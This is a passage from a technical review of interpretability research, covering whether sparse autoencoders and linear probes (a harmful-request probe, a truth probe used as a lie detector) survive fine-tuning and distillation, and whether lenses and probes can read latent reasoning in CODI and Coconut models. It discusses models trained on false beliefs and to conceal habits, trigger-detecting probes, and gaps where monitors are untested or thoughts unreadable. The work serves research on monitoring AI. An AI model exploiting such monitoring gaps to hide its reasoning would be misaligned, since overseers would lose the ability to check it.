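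Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same problem with models for specialised tasks. They tested existing SAEs on a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code and on MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. Before applying the SAEs, they compared the hidden states of each base model with those of its fine-tuned version. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. In line with this difference, the SAE held up reasonably well on MetaMath and deteriorated badly on the Python model, though some individual features seemed to survive there too.

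The Python model was fine-tuned from the chat version of Gemma 2B, so two rounds of fine-tuning separated it from the SAE's base model, compared with one for MetaMath. Kissane and colleagues had already found that the first round, chat tuning, was enough to break an SAE, so the Python training may have added little. The results therefore don't show that code disturbs a model more than mathematics does.

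Frozen SAEs also fail on a few tokens in models where they otherwise work. The hidden states at these tokens, mostly the start-of-text token and some line breaks, have extremely large norms. These tokens make up less than 1% of the total, and Kissane and colleagues excluded them from the results in the table above. Including them lowered the base SAE's explained variance on Mistral's chat version from 60.9% to 32.2% and raised its mean squared error from about 1,300 to more than 720,000.

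Training the base SAE on another five million tokens from the chat model repaired this, raising its explained variance to 65.4%. An SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens reached 69.4%, so starting from the base SAE took over 99% less data. The team did not check whether the repaired SAE's features were as easy to interpret.

### A harm probe on distilled models

Refitting a probe takes little compute, but someone must supply new labels each time. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether refitting is necessary for a probe that detects harmful requests. It uses four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has a chat version from its own developer and a reasoning version from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning versions by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base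 models to imitate written solutions. It used 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1 and did no reinforcement learning on the base models.

Tsatsos trained the probe on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "kill". He recorded the residual stream at one layer, averaged it over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and fitted a logistic regression. He sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, always tested the probe on a group left out of its training, and chose the layer using only the other seven groups.

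He then applied the base model's probe to both successors without changing anything, including the numbers that rescale each coordinate. For comparison, he also fitted a new probe on each successor. To measure rotation, he took the difference between the average unsafe and the average safe hidden state in each model and computed the angle between the two differences. The AUROC of the probe on the base model was 0.878 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.908 for Llama, 0.899 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.931 for Qwen2.5-32B. On the successors it was as follows:

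| Successor | Rotation | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
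| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probe's score differed from its score on the base model by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models. These differences slightly overstate how well the probe transferred, because safe and unsafe prompts were easier to tell apart in the distilled and chat models. The frozen probe scored worse than a refitted probe in all eight cases, by up to 0.033. The small averages also understate the uncertainty. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the data are compatible with a true loss of 0.045.

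Losses on some groups of prompts were also larger than the average. When Tsatsos fixed one layer for each family instead of choosing it anew for every test group, the frozen probe lost 0.019 on the distilled Llama. Most of that loss came from prompts about historical events, where the probe lost 0.125, and prompts about privacy, where it lost 0.062.

### Why the rotation did so little harm

An angle of 35° still corresponds to a cosine of 0.82, far above the chance level in a space of several thousand dimensions. Tsatsos also constructed 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as much as the harm direction. It rotated the direction for prompt length even more.

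We can use the earlier two-dimensional example to estimate how much damage such a rotation ought to do. For class centres that lie d′ standard deviations apart, the general formula is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

and a rotation by θ leaves the frozen probe with d′ cos θ. On the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the refitted probe's AUROC of 0.881 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.67. Multiplying by cos 34.9° gives 1.37, and so the frozen probe should score about 0.83. In fact it scored 0.875.

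Across the four distilled models, the frozen probe kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angle. A likely reason is that a probe's score depends only on movement along its own direction w. If distillation moves the unsafe prompts at right angles to w, the measured angle grows but every score stays the same. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it comes from only four models and did not appear consistently in the chat versions. He also found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC, and he recommends testing a probe directly instead of inferring its quality from the angle.

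The frozen probe flagged more harmless prompts on the distilled models, a problem that AUROC does not show. Tsatsos also tested it on OR-Bench, a different set of prompts, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless. The probe's AUROC there changed by only −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models, but at its default threshold, the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled ones. The scores had evidently moved up, much as in the two-dimensional example of the previous section, so a developer who reuses such a probe would have to set a new threshold.

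The probe may also be responding partly to alarming wording rather than to harm itself. It beat a classifier that sees only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. If so, it may survive fine-tuning more easily than a probe for a subtler property, because every fine-tuned model still has to process the wording.

Tsatsos originally planned to include models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, he tried one such checkpoint for each base model, from a public collection called SimpleRL-Zoo. The checkpoints' hidden states were almost identical to those of the base models, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The frozen probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. He dropped these checkpoints because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives changes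 to a model. The difference in cosine similarity still suggests that imitating a larger model's text can move hidden states much further than training on reward does, which is the opposite of what the conjecture about alien representations would lead us to expect.

### A truth probe after training on false beliefs

A frozen probe did much worse in one experiment that targeted the model's beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents about an alternative reality that contains invented companies and people. Researchers use such documents to create test models with known false beliefs or hidden habits. The usual method is to train the chat model directly. The team's alternative, grafting, is to train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the chat model:

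θ_grafted = θ_chat + Δ

Here θ is a model's weights, and Δ is the change learned on the base model. In a second stage, the team trained the models on chat transcripts to hide their habits.

The frozen tool was a truth probe, which the team had fitted on the unmodified chat model with unrelated factual statements. They then used it to separate statements about real people and things from statements about fictional ones. Averaged over four versions of each model, its AUROC was:

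| Model | Before training | After the documents: direct / grafted | After concealment training: direct / grafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.83 |

The fall from 0.84 to 0.65 is far larger than anything Tsatsos measured, but the probe's failure may not fully explain it. After direct training on the documents, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%. The labels describe the real world, so if the model now treats Harry Potter as a real person, even a probe that tracks its beliefs perfectly will score lower.

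Llama's results complicate this explanation. Its answers drifted about as badly as Qwen's, with the gap between the probabilities it gave to real and made-up things shrinking from 78 to 23 percentage points, compared with 87 to 31 for Qwen. Yet the frozen probe still ranked real things above made-up ones almost as well as before. AUROC alone cannot show whether Llama's hidden states kept the distinction while its answers blurred it, or whether the probe relies on something that the answers don't depend on.

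Someone who wants to use a truth probe as a lie detector needs to know which of the two explanations is right. If the coordinates have moved, the probe needs refitting. But if the model's beliefs have changed, refitting the probe on statements that are true in the real world could make it stop tracking what the model believes.

### What predicts success

Shared starting weights seem to matter more for a frozen tool than shared text. A frozen SAE failed on McCann's Pythia models, which differed only in their random starting weights. Frozen tools mostly work on chat and distilled models, which have different data from their base model but start from its weights. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), cited by Tsatsos, trained models to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction for detecting the trigger also worked across models with different hidden goals, provided that they had the same base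 model.

Among models with the same base, the natural next guess is the amount of further training, or how far it moved the hidden states. The cosines that these studies report fit this fairly well:

| Successor | Average cosine with the base model | Frozen tool | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning checkpoints | at least 0.9998 | harm probe | almost no change |
| MetaMath | 0.96 | SAE | reasonable |
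| Distilled reasoning models | 0.79 to 0.96 | harm probe | small change |
| Gemma 2B trained on Python | 0.67 | SAE | poor |

The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different texts and layers, and a few very large coordinates can dominate a cosine. When Tsatsos measured rotation without rescaling the coordinates, the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts. SAEs may also tolerate less movement than probes, because an SAE has to reconstruct the whole state, while a probe uses only one direction.

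The amount of training alone is a poor guide to how well a probe survives. The distilled models learned from 800,000 samples, and the harm probe's performance barely dropped. Nutter and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, yet the truth probe's score fell by 0.19 on Qwen, and the second round of training then recovered part of that loss. The content of the training evidently matters too. Documents that blur fact and fiction bear directly on what a truth probe detects, whereas worked solutions to reasoning problems have little to do with whether a request is harmful.

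The choice of layer made less difference than one might expect. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer, but the largest loss at any layer was 0.030, with a simpler probe that uses only the difference between the class averages. Feature Drift found somewhat more tokens with diverging states in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, but the frozen SAEs worked at all three depths. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea point out one trivial exception, which is that any tool applied to the lower layers will transfer perfectly if the developer leaves those layers untouched during fine-tuning.

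The lack of testing on new tokens is a more serious gap in the evidence. Chat models receive special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and base models have seldom or never seen these used that way. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active on these markers, and that the features' activity drops sharply without them. But Tsatsos gave the chat models plain prompts without markers, and Kissane and colleagues' main results also come from plain text. *Gemma Scope* excluded the markers before the user's message when fitting its chat SAEs, because the hidden states there are so large. Frozen tools have therefore been tested least at the positions that appear to determine whether a chat model refuses.

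A frozen tool also depends on the base model having encoded the property. The base models did encode harmfulness, since the probes already reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on them. Refusal is an intermediate case because the base model has usable directions, but they respond to other inputs. If a property appears only during fine-tuning, such as a goal a developer trained into the model, the base model has no examples of it for a tool to learn from. A frozen SAE might still pick it up as an unusual combination of old features, but a probe for it has to be trained on the fine-tuned model.

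## Can the tools read reasoning compressed from text into vectors?

Chat and distilled models still read and write tokens, so each of their hidden states has a counterpart in the base model. Although CODI learns its reasoning from text, its continuous thoughts are a harder test for the tools. The base model never received a vector in place of a word, so it has no hidden states that correspond to them.

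### How CODI learns to reason in vectors

Shen and colleagues trained CODI mainly on GSM8k-Aug, a set of 385,000 school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. The solutions consist of bare equations, such as "10 ÷ 5 = 2", with no prose in between. Each problem contributes three losses to the same network:

1. The teacher loss covers the written equations and the answer.
2. The student loss covers only the answer after the six continuous thoughts. A marker opens the reasoning, and a small two-layer network transforms each last hidden state before it becomes the next input. After six repeats, a second marker closes the reasoning.
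3. The alignment loss compares the two runs' hidden states at the colon of "The answer is:", a prompt that both tasks contain.

The total is a weighted sum:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_align

L_align = (1/M) Σₗ |sg[hₗ(teacher)] − hₗ(student)|

M is the number of layers, and hₗ is the hidden state at the colon in layer l. The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means training treats the teacher's state as fixed and adjusts only the student's.

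By the time the teacher reaches the colon, it has attended to all the written equations, so its hidden state there should reflect the whole calculation. Shen and colleagues delete the last equation from every training solution because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. When they left it in, the GPT-2 version's accuracy on GSM8k, a standard set of such problems, fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. GPT-2 gets 44.1% when trained to write out its reasoning and 19.1% when trained to answer immediately.

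### What could keep the vectors close to words

Several parts of the training recipe might keep the continuous thoughts readable, even though they have no target of their own. The network starts from a pretrained text model, whose last layer already produces states that the unembedding can decode. The same weights are also still trained on written reasoning, so the network can reuse the state that precedes a written "8" as a continuous thought.

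The alignment loss may also help. The same attention at the colon collects numbers from written tokens in the teacher task and from continuous thoughts in the student task, which may be easiest if a thought resembles a written number. The small two-layer network could make that resemblance less necessary by translating other kinds of thoughts into usable input. However, the network doesn't seem to matter much, since accuracy fell only to 42.5% without it.

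Shen and colleagues ran two experiments that removed parts of the training method. In the first, they used a separate, already trained teacher and a student that never learned to write reasoning. Accuracy fell to 27.1%, and the continuous thoughts no longer decoded to anything meaningful. In the second, they kept the separate teacher but also trained the student to write reasoning, and accuracy recovered to 42.2%.

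In the second experiment, Liang and Pan (2026, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*) trained small CODI models on sequences of calculations. They could still decode an intermediate value from the thoughts when they dropped only the alignment loss, but not when they also dropped the teacher's loss.

Both results suggest that learning to write the steps matters more for readability than the alignment does, which fits the conjecture that a verbal teacher keeps the vectors readable. Alignment does matter for accuracy. Without it, Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 scored only 24.5%, although it still wrote out its reasoning well. The first experiment is hard to interpret, however, because accuracy and readability collapsed together, and a model that cannot solve a problem may have no correct intermediate values to decode. A cleaner test would need a model that reasons well in vectors but never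 learned to write the steps.

### A three-step problem

Shen and colleagues applied the unembedding to the last hidden state of each thought, kept the top five tokens, and compared them with the intermediate results in the reference solution. Among correctly answered problems, the match rate was 97.1% for solutions with one intermediate result, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. These rates are hard to judge without a chance level. Five tokens from each of six thoughts give up to 30 chances to match an intermediate result, and the numbers in school arithmetic are often small, which makes chance matches more likely.

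A group of interpretability researchers ran a more controlled test on a CODI model built from Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote 20 problem templates and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, for a total of 1,000 prompts. Each problem takes three steps. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then every member recruits another 2:

3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens shows 8 at the third continuous thought and 16 at the fifth. Across all the prompts, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at these positions, even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. The final answer did not appear, presumably because the training solutions leave out the last step. At the other four thoughts, most tokens had very low probabilities, and the group couldn't easily interpret them.

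To test whether the model uses these values, the group replaced one thought at a time with an average over other prompts. Accuracy didn't change when those prompts had the same intermediate value, but it dropped noticeably when they had a different value and the replaced thought was the third or fifth. Averaging over different problems removes most of what is specific to any one of them, so the model seems to rely on the value itself in these two vectors. Replacing thoughts after the fifth with random vectors didn't reduce accuracy.

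A stricter test is whether a replacement changes the answer to the one it predicts. Suppose the fifth thought in the team problem is replaced with one taken from problems whose second value is 20. If the model uses it, the answer should become 8 + 20 = 28. The group found that the model gave the expected new answer much more often with this kind of replacement than with no patching or a random vector, but still not very often. One reason may be that the model can still work out part of the solution from the original numbers in the prompt.

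The group therefore also removed the numbers from the prompt by averaging its hidden states over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original continuous thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Thoughts averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while thoughts with different values did not help.

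So the vectors carry usable values but are far from replacing the prompt. In the team problem, the last step needs only 8 and 16, so a model that relied only on its vectors should have scored well above 20% on similar problems.

The vectors also add less than Shen and colleagues' comparison suggests. Their Llama version of CODI scored 55.6% on GSM8k, compared with 30.9% for a separate model trained only to answer directly. But CODI also learns from worked solutions, which could improve its direct answers too. To separate the two effects, the group trained one model that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. It scored 36.7% directly, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with continuous thoughts. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, continuous thoughts raised accuracy more, from 67.8% to 83.3%.

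### Why every other thought looks empty

Shen and colleagues had noticed that readable thoughts in GPT-2 alternate with seemingly meaningless ones, and guessed that the model needs more than one pass to complete a calculation. *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) gives a more specific explanation, that odd-numbered steps compute and even-numbered steps store the numbers. Its evidence comes from attention patterns, patching and other interventions on CODI. Disturbing numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

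*neverix's Shortform* reports the same alternation in a small replication on GPT-2. Odd-numbered thoughts usually attended to the two numbers in a calculation, and their top token was the result. Even-numbered thoughts attended mostly to the thought just before them and decoded to what looked like random characters. Later calculations attended to these even-numbered thoughts to get the earlier results.

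If this is right, the logit lens fails at exactly the steps where the model stores a number for later use. Such a step only has to hold the number in a form that later attention can read, and that form need not match the unembedding. A tool with fitted parameters might find the number where the logit lens shows noise, as with the rotated layer in the earlier example.

The patching results on Llama don't fit this account very well, since only replacing the readable third and fifth vectors changed the answers. The two models may store numbers differently. The studies may also number the vectors differently, because CODI produces one at the opening marker before the first of its six repeats. Someone who counts from zero would call the third and fifth vectors 2 and 4, so the "odd" steps of one study could be the "even" steps of another.

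The alternation may not come from CODI's training. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for it in several versions of GPT-2. They found similar alternation in Coconut and in a model that had learned only written reasoning, which they forced to process thought positions it had never seen in training. CODI alternated between intermediate results and formatting tokens. Written equations also alternate between numbers and symbols, so the pattern may come from the text these models learned to produce.

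Aswal and colleagues also trained a CODI model on Llama 3.2 1B, and it did not show the alternation. This seems to contradict the result from the group that found 8 and 16 at fixed positions in the same base model. But that group used templates with exactly two intermediate values, while Aswal and colleagues averaged over GSM8k problems of varying length. If the position of a value depends on the problem, averaging would blur the pattern. The two CODI models also came from separate training runs, and nobody knows how much the position of a value varies between runs.

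### Longer chains

Three steps are few, and Liang and Pan tested what happens with up to 31. Their main model is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads, which learns to update a number repeatedly:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the first update gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which becomes 14, and the second gives 14 × 3 + 1 = 43. The teacher writes out 7, 14 and 43. The student must answer 43 after six continuous thoughts.

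| Updates | Intermediate values that the lens and probes find in the thoughts |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | the only one (14 in the example) |
| 3 | both, in most training runs |
| 4 to 31 | the last one, sometimes the last two |
| long chains with a prime number in place of 50 | none |

With two updates, the logit lens gave the intermediate value an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the thought. Linear probes, which Liang and Pan fitted only on problems the model had answered correctly, recovered the value almost perfectly from all six thoughts, compared with 2% for guessing. The tools did not find the last input, 3, in the thoughts, which the model takes directly from the prompt when it answers.

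The intermediate value was readable in every thought, but some thoughts affected the answer more than others. Liang and Pan replaced single hidden states with states from a problem that had the same last input but a different intermediate value. Replacing the state at the opening marker switched the answer to that of the other problem 90% of the time. Replacing it at the second thought did so 72% of the time, and replacing it at the fifth almost never did.

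The late copies still have some use. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the markers and to all but one of the thoughts, the second thought alone preserved 97% accuracy and the fifth alone 47%. Replacing a late copy probably has little effect because the model can still get the old value from an earlier one.

With four or more updates, the tools couldn't read most of the chain. Liang and Pan tried between 1 and 20 thoughts and networks with up to seven layers, but neither more thoughts nor more layers helped. Probes failed along with the logit lens, so the problem isn't just that the unembedding uses the wrong coordinates. Patching showed that some information about previous inputs passes through the thoughts, generally more about the later ones. But the model doesn't seem to keep a separate, readable record of each step.

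Liang and Pan attribute this to shortcuts that the task allows. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders mod 50, so 3 and 8, for example, both become 30, and the difference between them no longer affects later steps. About three in five of the possible multipliers lose information this way. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few updates and a rough summary of what came before, so the model can succeed fairly often without tracking the whole chain.

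A prime modulus such as 41 removes the shortcut because no multiplier then merges two values. CODI's accuracy was 8.7% with 41 and 44.0% with 50, while a model that wrote out every step scored 100% on both. Because CODI mostly fails at the task with 41, it may have no intermediate values for the lens to find, so their absence does not show that the lens failed.

The shortcuts also appear outside modular arithmetic. Liang and Pan repeated the experiment with random lookup tables instead of the formula. When some of the tables merged values, the model again showed every step of short problems, this time up to four steps, but only the last intermediate value of longer ones. When no table merged values, the trace disappeared on long problems.

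One comparison model, an ordinary three-layer transformer, was trained to give only the final answer, yet each intermediate value was still readable at the next input token. So a network can develop readable steps without ever seeing them written, but in this case a change as small as going from three layers to five was enough to make them unreadable.

### Does fitting a tool help?

A fitted tool such as the tuned lens might find more in the empty-looking thoughts and the longer chains than the logit lens did, but there is little evidence on this. Most of it comes from three exploratory posts on the forum LessWrong, the last of which is *Latent reasoning sprint 3*. The posts use the same public Llama model as the template experiments and examine only a few prompts in detail.

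The author fitted one tuned lens on the hidden states of ordinary text tokens, using 500 GSM8k problems, and another on the continuous thoughts. The second lens did worse than the first on continuous thoughts, even though it was fitted on them. From the sixth thought on, it returned only the marker that closes the reasoning. A version fitted on odd-numbered thoughts returned only numbers, even at the position before the latent reasoning began, and a version fitted on even-numbered thoughts tended to return words and line breaks. The lens fitted on thoughts also failed on ordinary tokens.

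The author took this as a sign of overfitting, and suggested that continuous thoughts must lie close to ordinary text states because the lens fitted on text did better. The first conclusion is more convincing. This model's hidden states have 2,048 entries, so a tuned lens must fit more than four million parameters per layer. If the lens fitted on continuous thoughts also used 500 problems, it had only about 3,000 thoughts to learn from. With enough data, it might have beaten the lens fitted on text.

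The first post also reported that the lens fitted on text found the final answer in the thoughts, where the logit lens had shown only intermediate values. The prompt was the team problem, and the post gave the answer as 10, but the correct answer is 24. Ten is the sum of 3, 5 and 2, so the lens may have found a wrong guess by the model, or just a plausible number.

On another problem, whose answer is 360, the lens showed 720 and 350. *Latent reasoning sprint 3* calls these approximations, but there are so many numbers to choose from that finding one double the answer or ten below it proves little. The post acknowledges that the earlier finding may have been specific to its prompt.

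The author also fitted a linear probe to tell final answers from intermediate values, and it responded most strongly at the third and fifth thoughts. The training data contained about four intermediate values for every final answer, so a probe could reach about 80% accuracy by labeling every value "intermediate". Liang and Pan's probes are better evidence that refitting works on continuous thoughts, at least in a very small model with only 50 possible values.

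There is even less evidence on SAEs. *Scratchpad Thinking* used SAE-based probing on CODI as part of its case for the alternation. Other researchers have built sparse features into a latent-reasoning model, which changes the model instead of testing a tool on an existing one. No one seems to have tried a swap like the one Kissane and colleagues made for chat models, with one SAE fitted on text tokens and another on continuous thoughts. If the text SAE did nearly as well on the thoughts as the SAE fitted on them, that would be evidence that the thoughts are made of the same features as text, and much stronger evidence than a few decoded numbers.

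### Arithmetic is an easy case

The models in these experiments have about a billion parameters at most, and nearly all of them do arithmetic. Arithmetic suits the logit lens unusually well because a small number is usually a single token, so one vector can decode to a complete intermediate result. The researchers also know which number to look for, and with fixed templates they know roughly where it should appear.

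Even the one attempt to include another subject provides little evidence about readability. The group that wrote the templates also trained its model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, but the model did no better with continuous thoughts than when it answered directly (66.9% against 67.2%). The group expects that the vectors may get harder to read in more capable models trained on broader tasks. For instance, no single token expresses an intention to mislead a user, and nobody would know in advance which thought to check.

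## Do those vectors carry the reasoning that the tools read?

A lens can show a correct intermediate result in a vector even if the model doesn't need that vector to reach its answer. Patching showed that CODI's answers depend partly on its vectors, at least in short arithmetic problems. The evidence for such dependence is weaker in Coconut, because several teams have removed its continuous thoughts and got the same answers.

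### How Coconut learns

Coconut's training runs in stages. One of its test sets is ProsQA, a collection of logic puzzles about invented categories, which Hao and colleagues created. Each puzzle lists dozens of facts and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The written solution to one of them is:

1. Tom is a bompus.
2. Every bompus is a wumpus.
3. Every wumpus is a zhorpus.

The model first learns to write all three steps and then answer that Tom is a zhorpus. In the next stage, a continuous thought takes the place of step 1, and the model writes only steps 2 and 3 and the answer. Another stage replaces step 2, and so on until only thoughts and the answer remain. If c thoughts replace each step, the loss at stage k is

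L_k = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | question, k·c thoughts, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the remaining steps and the answer. Hao and colleagues set c to 1 for logic puzzles and 2 for GSM8k.

Unlike CODI, Coconut has no alignment loss, and by its last stage it no longer trains on written reasoning. So its thoughts don't have to contain any information if the model can already predict the answer from the question.

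The training stages strongly affect accuracy. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the last stage from the start, its accuracy on ProsQA fell from 97.0% to 76.1%, no better than a model trained only on answers. When they kept the stages but deleted the written steps without putting thoughts in their place, accuracy was still 95.5%. On GSM8k, leaving out the thoughts lowered accuracy much more, from 34.1% to 21.6%.

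### Answers without thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether finished models need their thoughts. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which normally produce six thoughts. They closed the reasoning early, after anywhere from zero to five thoughts, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. For comparison, they also cut written reasoning short, one step at a time. Besides GSM8k-Aug and ProsQA, they used ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles with fewer false trails. On average, the models needed the following share of their reasoning to reach a stable answer:

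| Model | GSM8k-Aug | ProsQA | ProntoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama, written reasoning | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama, Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave their final answer with no thoughts. On arithmetic, they needed one to four of the six thoughts.

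Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced every thought with the average vector for its position, which removes whatever is specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k-Aug with GPT-2, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) similarly reports that removing Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA changed the predictions by at most 1.0%, with GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2.

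Like the group with the arithmetic templates, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. They wanted to find out why Coconut beats models that learn only from answers. The GPT-2 version with Coconut scored 94.2% on ProsQA whether it answered directly or after continuous thoughts. A separate model that had never seen written steps scored 76.0%. Learning from written steps evidently made the model better at answering, even without intermediate reasoning.

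The same experiment makes the thoughts look less useful on arithmetic too. Accuracy on GSM8k-Aug ranged from 2.4 points lower to 5.9 points higher with the thoughts than with direct answers. The 2.4-point loss was for CODI on Llama, where the earlier group had measured a gain of 4.9 points. Training one model to answer in three ways may have weakened the thoughts, since Coconut on GPT-2 scored 22.1% with them in this experiment but 33.1% when trained for continuous reasoning alone.

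The logic puzzles may also be easier than they look. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that repeatedly moving to the category that leads to the most others solves every ProntoQA puzzle. A model could do this by counting how often the puzzle mentions each name, although they didn't show that the models do so. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) edited the facts in ProsQA puzzles so that the other answer became correct. Models became less responsive to these edits when their reasoning became fully continuous during training.

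These results undermine an influential reading of Coconut. Hao and colleagues had found that the first thought gives several categories a noticeable probability, and that the second concentrates on fewer. They concluded that the model searches several paths at once. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the category with the highest probability is simply the model's final answer, which it could have given without any thoughts. (Small models that learn continuous thoughts from scratch seem to behave differently.)

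If removing a thought leaves the answer unchanged, the thought may still influence the answer when it is present. Aswal and colleagues point out that another circuit may supply the same answer when the thought is missing.

### Finding written solutions in the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for written reasoning only in the arithmetic models, because only those needed their thoughts. They applied the logit lens to each thought and kept the top ten tokens. One problem asks how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each:

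10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

In Coconut on GPT-2, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appear in that order as top tokens. A search program checks this automatically by working backwards from the answer through a known solution. It looks for each step's inputs at earlier positions and succeeds only if it can place every step. A looser version also accepts inputs that appear in the question.

With the looser version, the program found a complete solution in 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 and in 65 to 71% of those from the other three models. Without numbers from the question, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to 8 to 17% for the other models, because those models mostly store results and not inputs. As a baseline, the program tried five random solutions from other problems and found at least one of them 2 to 8% of the time. A harder baseline would have used wrong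 solutions made from the question's own numbers.

Longer solutions were harder to find. On GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. Some of the failures come from the method, because the lens works poorly on numbers that take up several tokens, and a model may use a valid solution that isn't on the list.

When the model answered incorrectly, the program found a correct solution 24 to 36% of the time. For example, one problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she has $100 after receiving $5 a week for eight weeks. The model added the $40 she received instead of subtracting it, and answered 140. The lens also showed the right answer, 60, but ranked it lower.

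The gap between correct and wrong answers is smaller than it looks because the program first requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model answers correctly, but it was true for only 46.5 to 56.0% of wrong answers. Among the wrong answers that passed this check, the program therefore found a full solution between 43 and 77% of the time.

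In a second method, which doesn't require a known solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe assume that the highest-ranked whole number in a thought is the result of a step, and try to work out which calculation produced it. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals ever given out. One thought shows 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When they changed the 5 to a 6, the thought showed 16. This fits the first calculation, whereas the second would give 18.

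They made three such changes for each step. In correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a whole solution 93% of the time if one successful change per step was enough, and 67% if all three had to succeed. The stricter figure is more informative, since the wrong calculation in the medal example also passed one of its three tests. In wrong answers the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower, perhaps because the model had skipped a step. A monitor could therefore treat the failure to find a verified solution as a warning, but only on problems the method can handle. Those were the 460 of the 1,319 test problems whose numbers are all different and fit in single tokens.

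Changing the question shows that a thought depends on the question, but not that the answer depends on the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make no causal claim for either method. They suspect that training on written solutions may produce the readable steps, and that the lens could fail on models that learn continuous reasoning during pretraining.

### Perturbing and swapping thoughts

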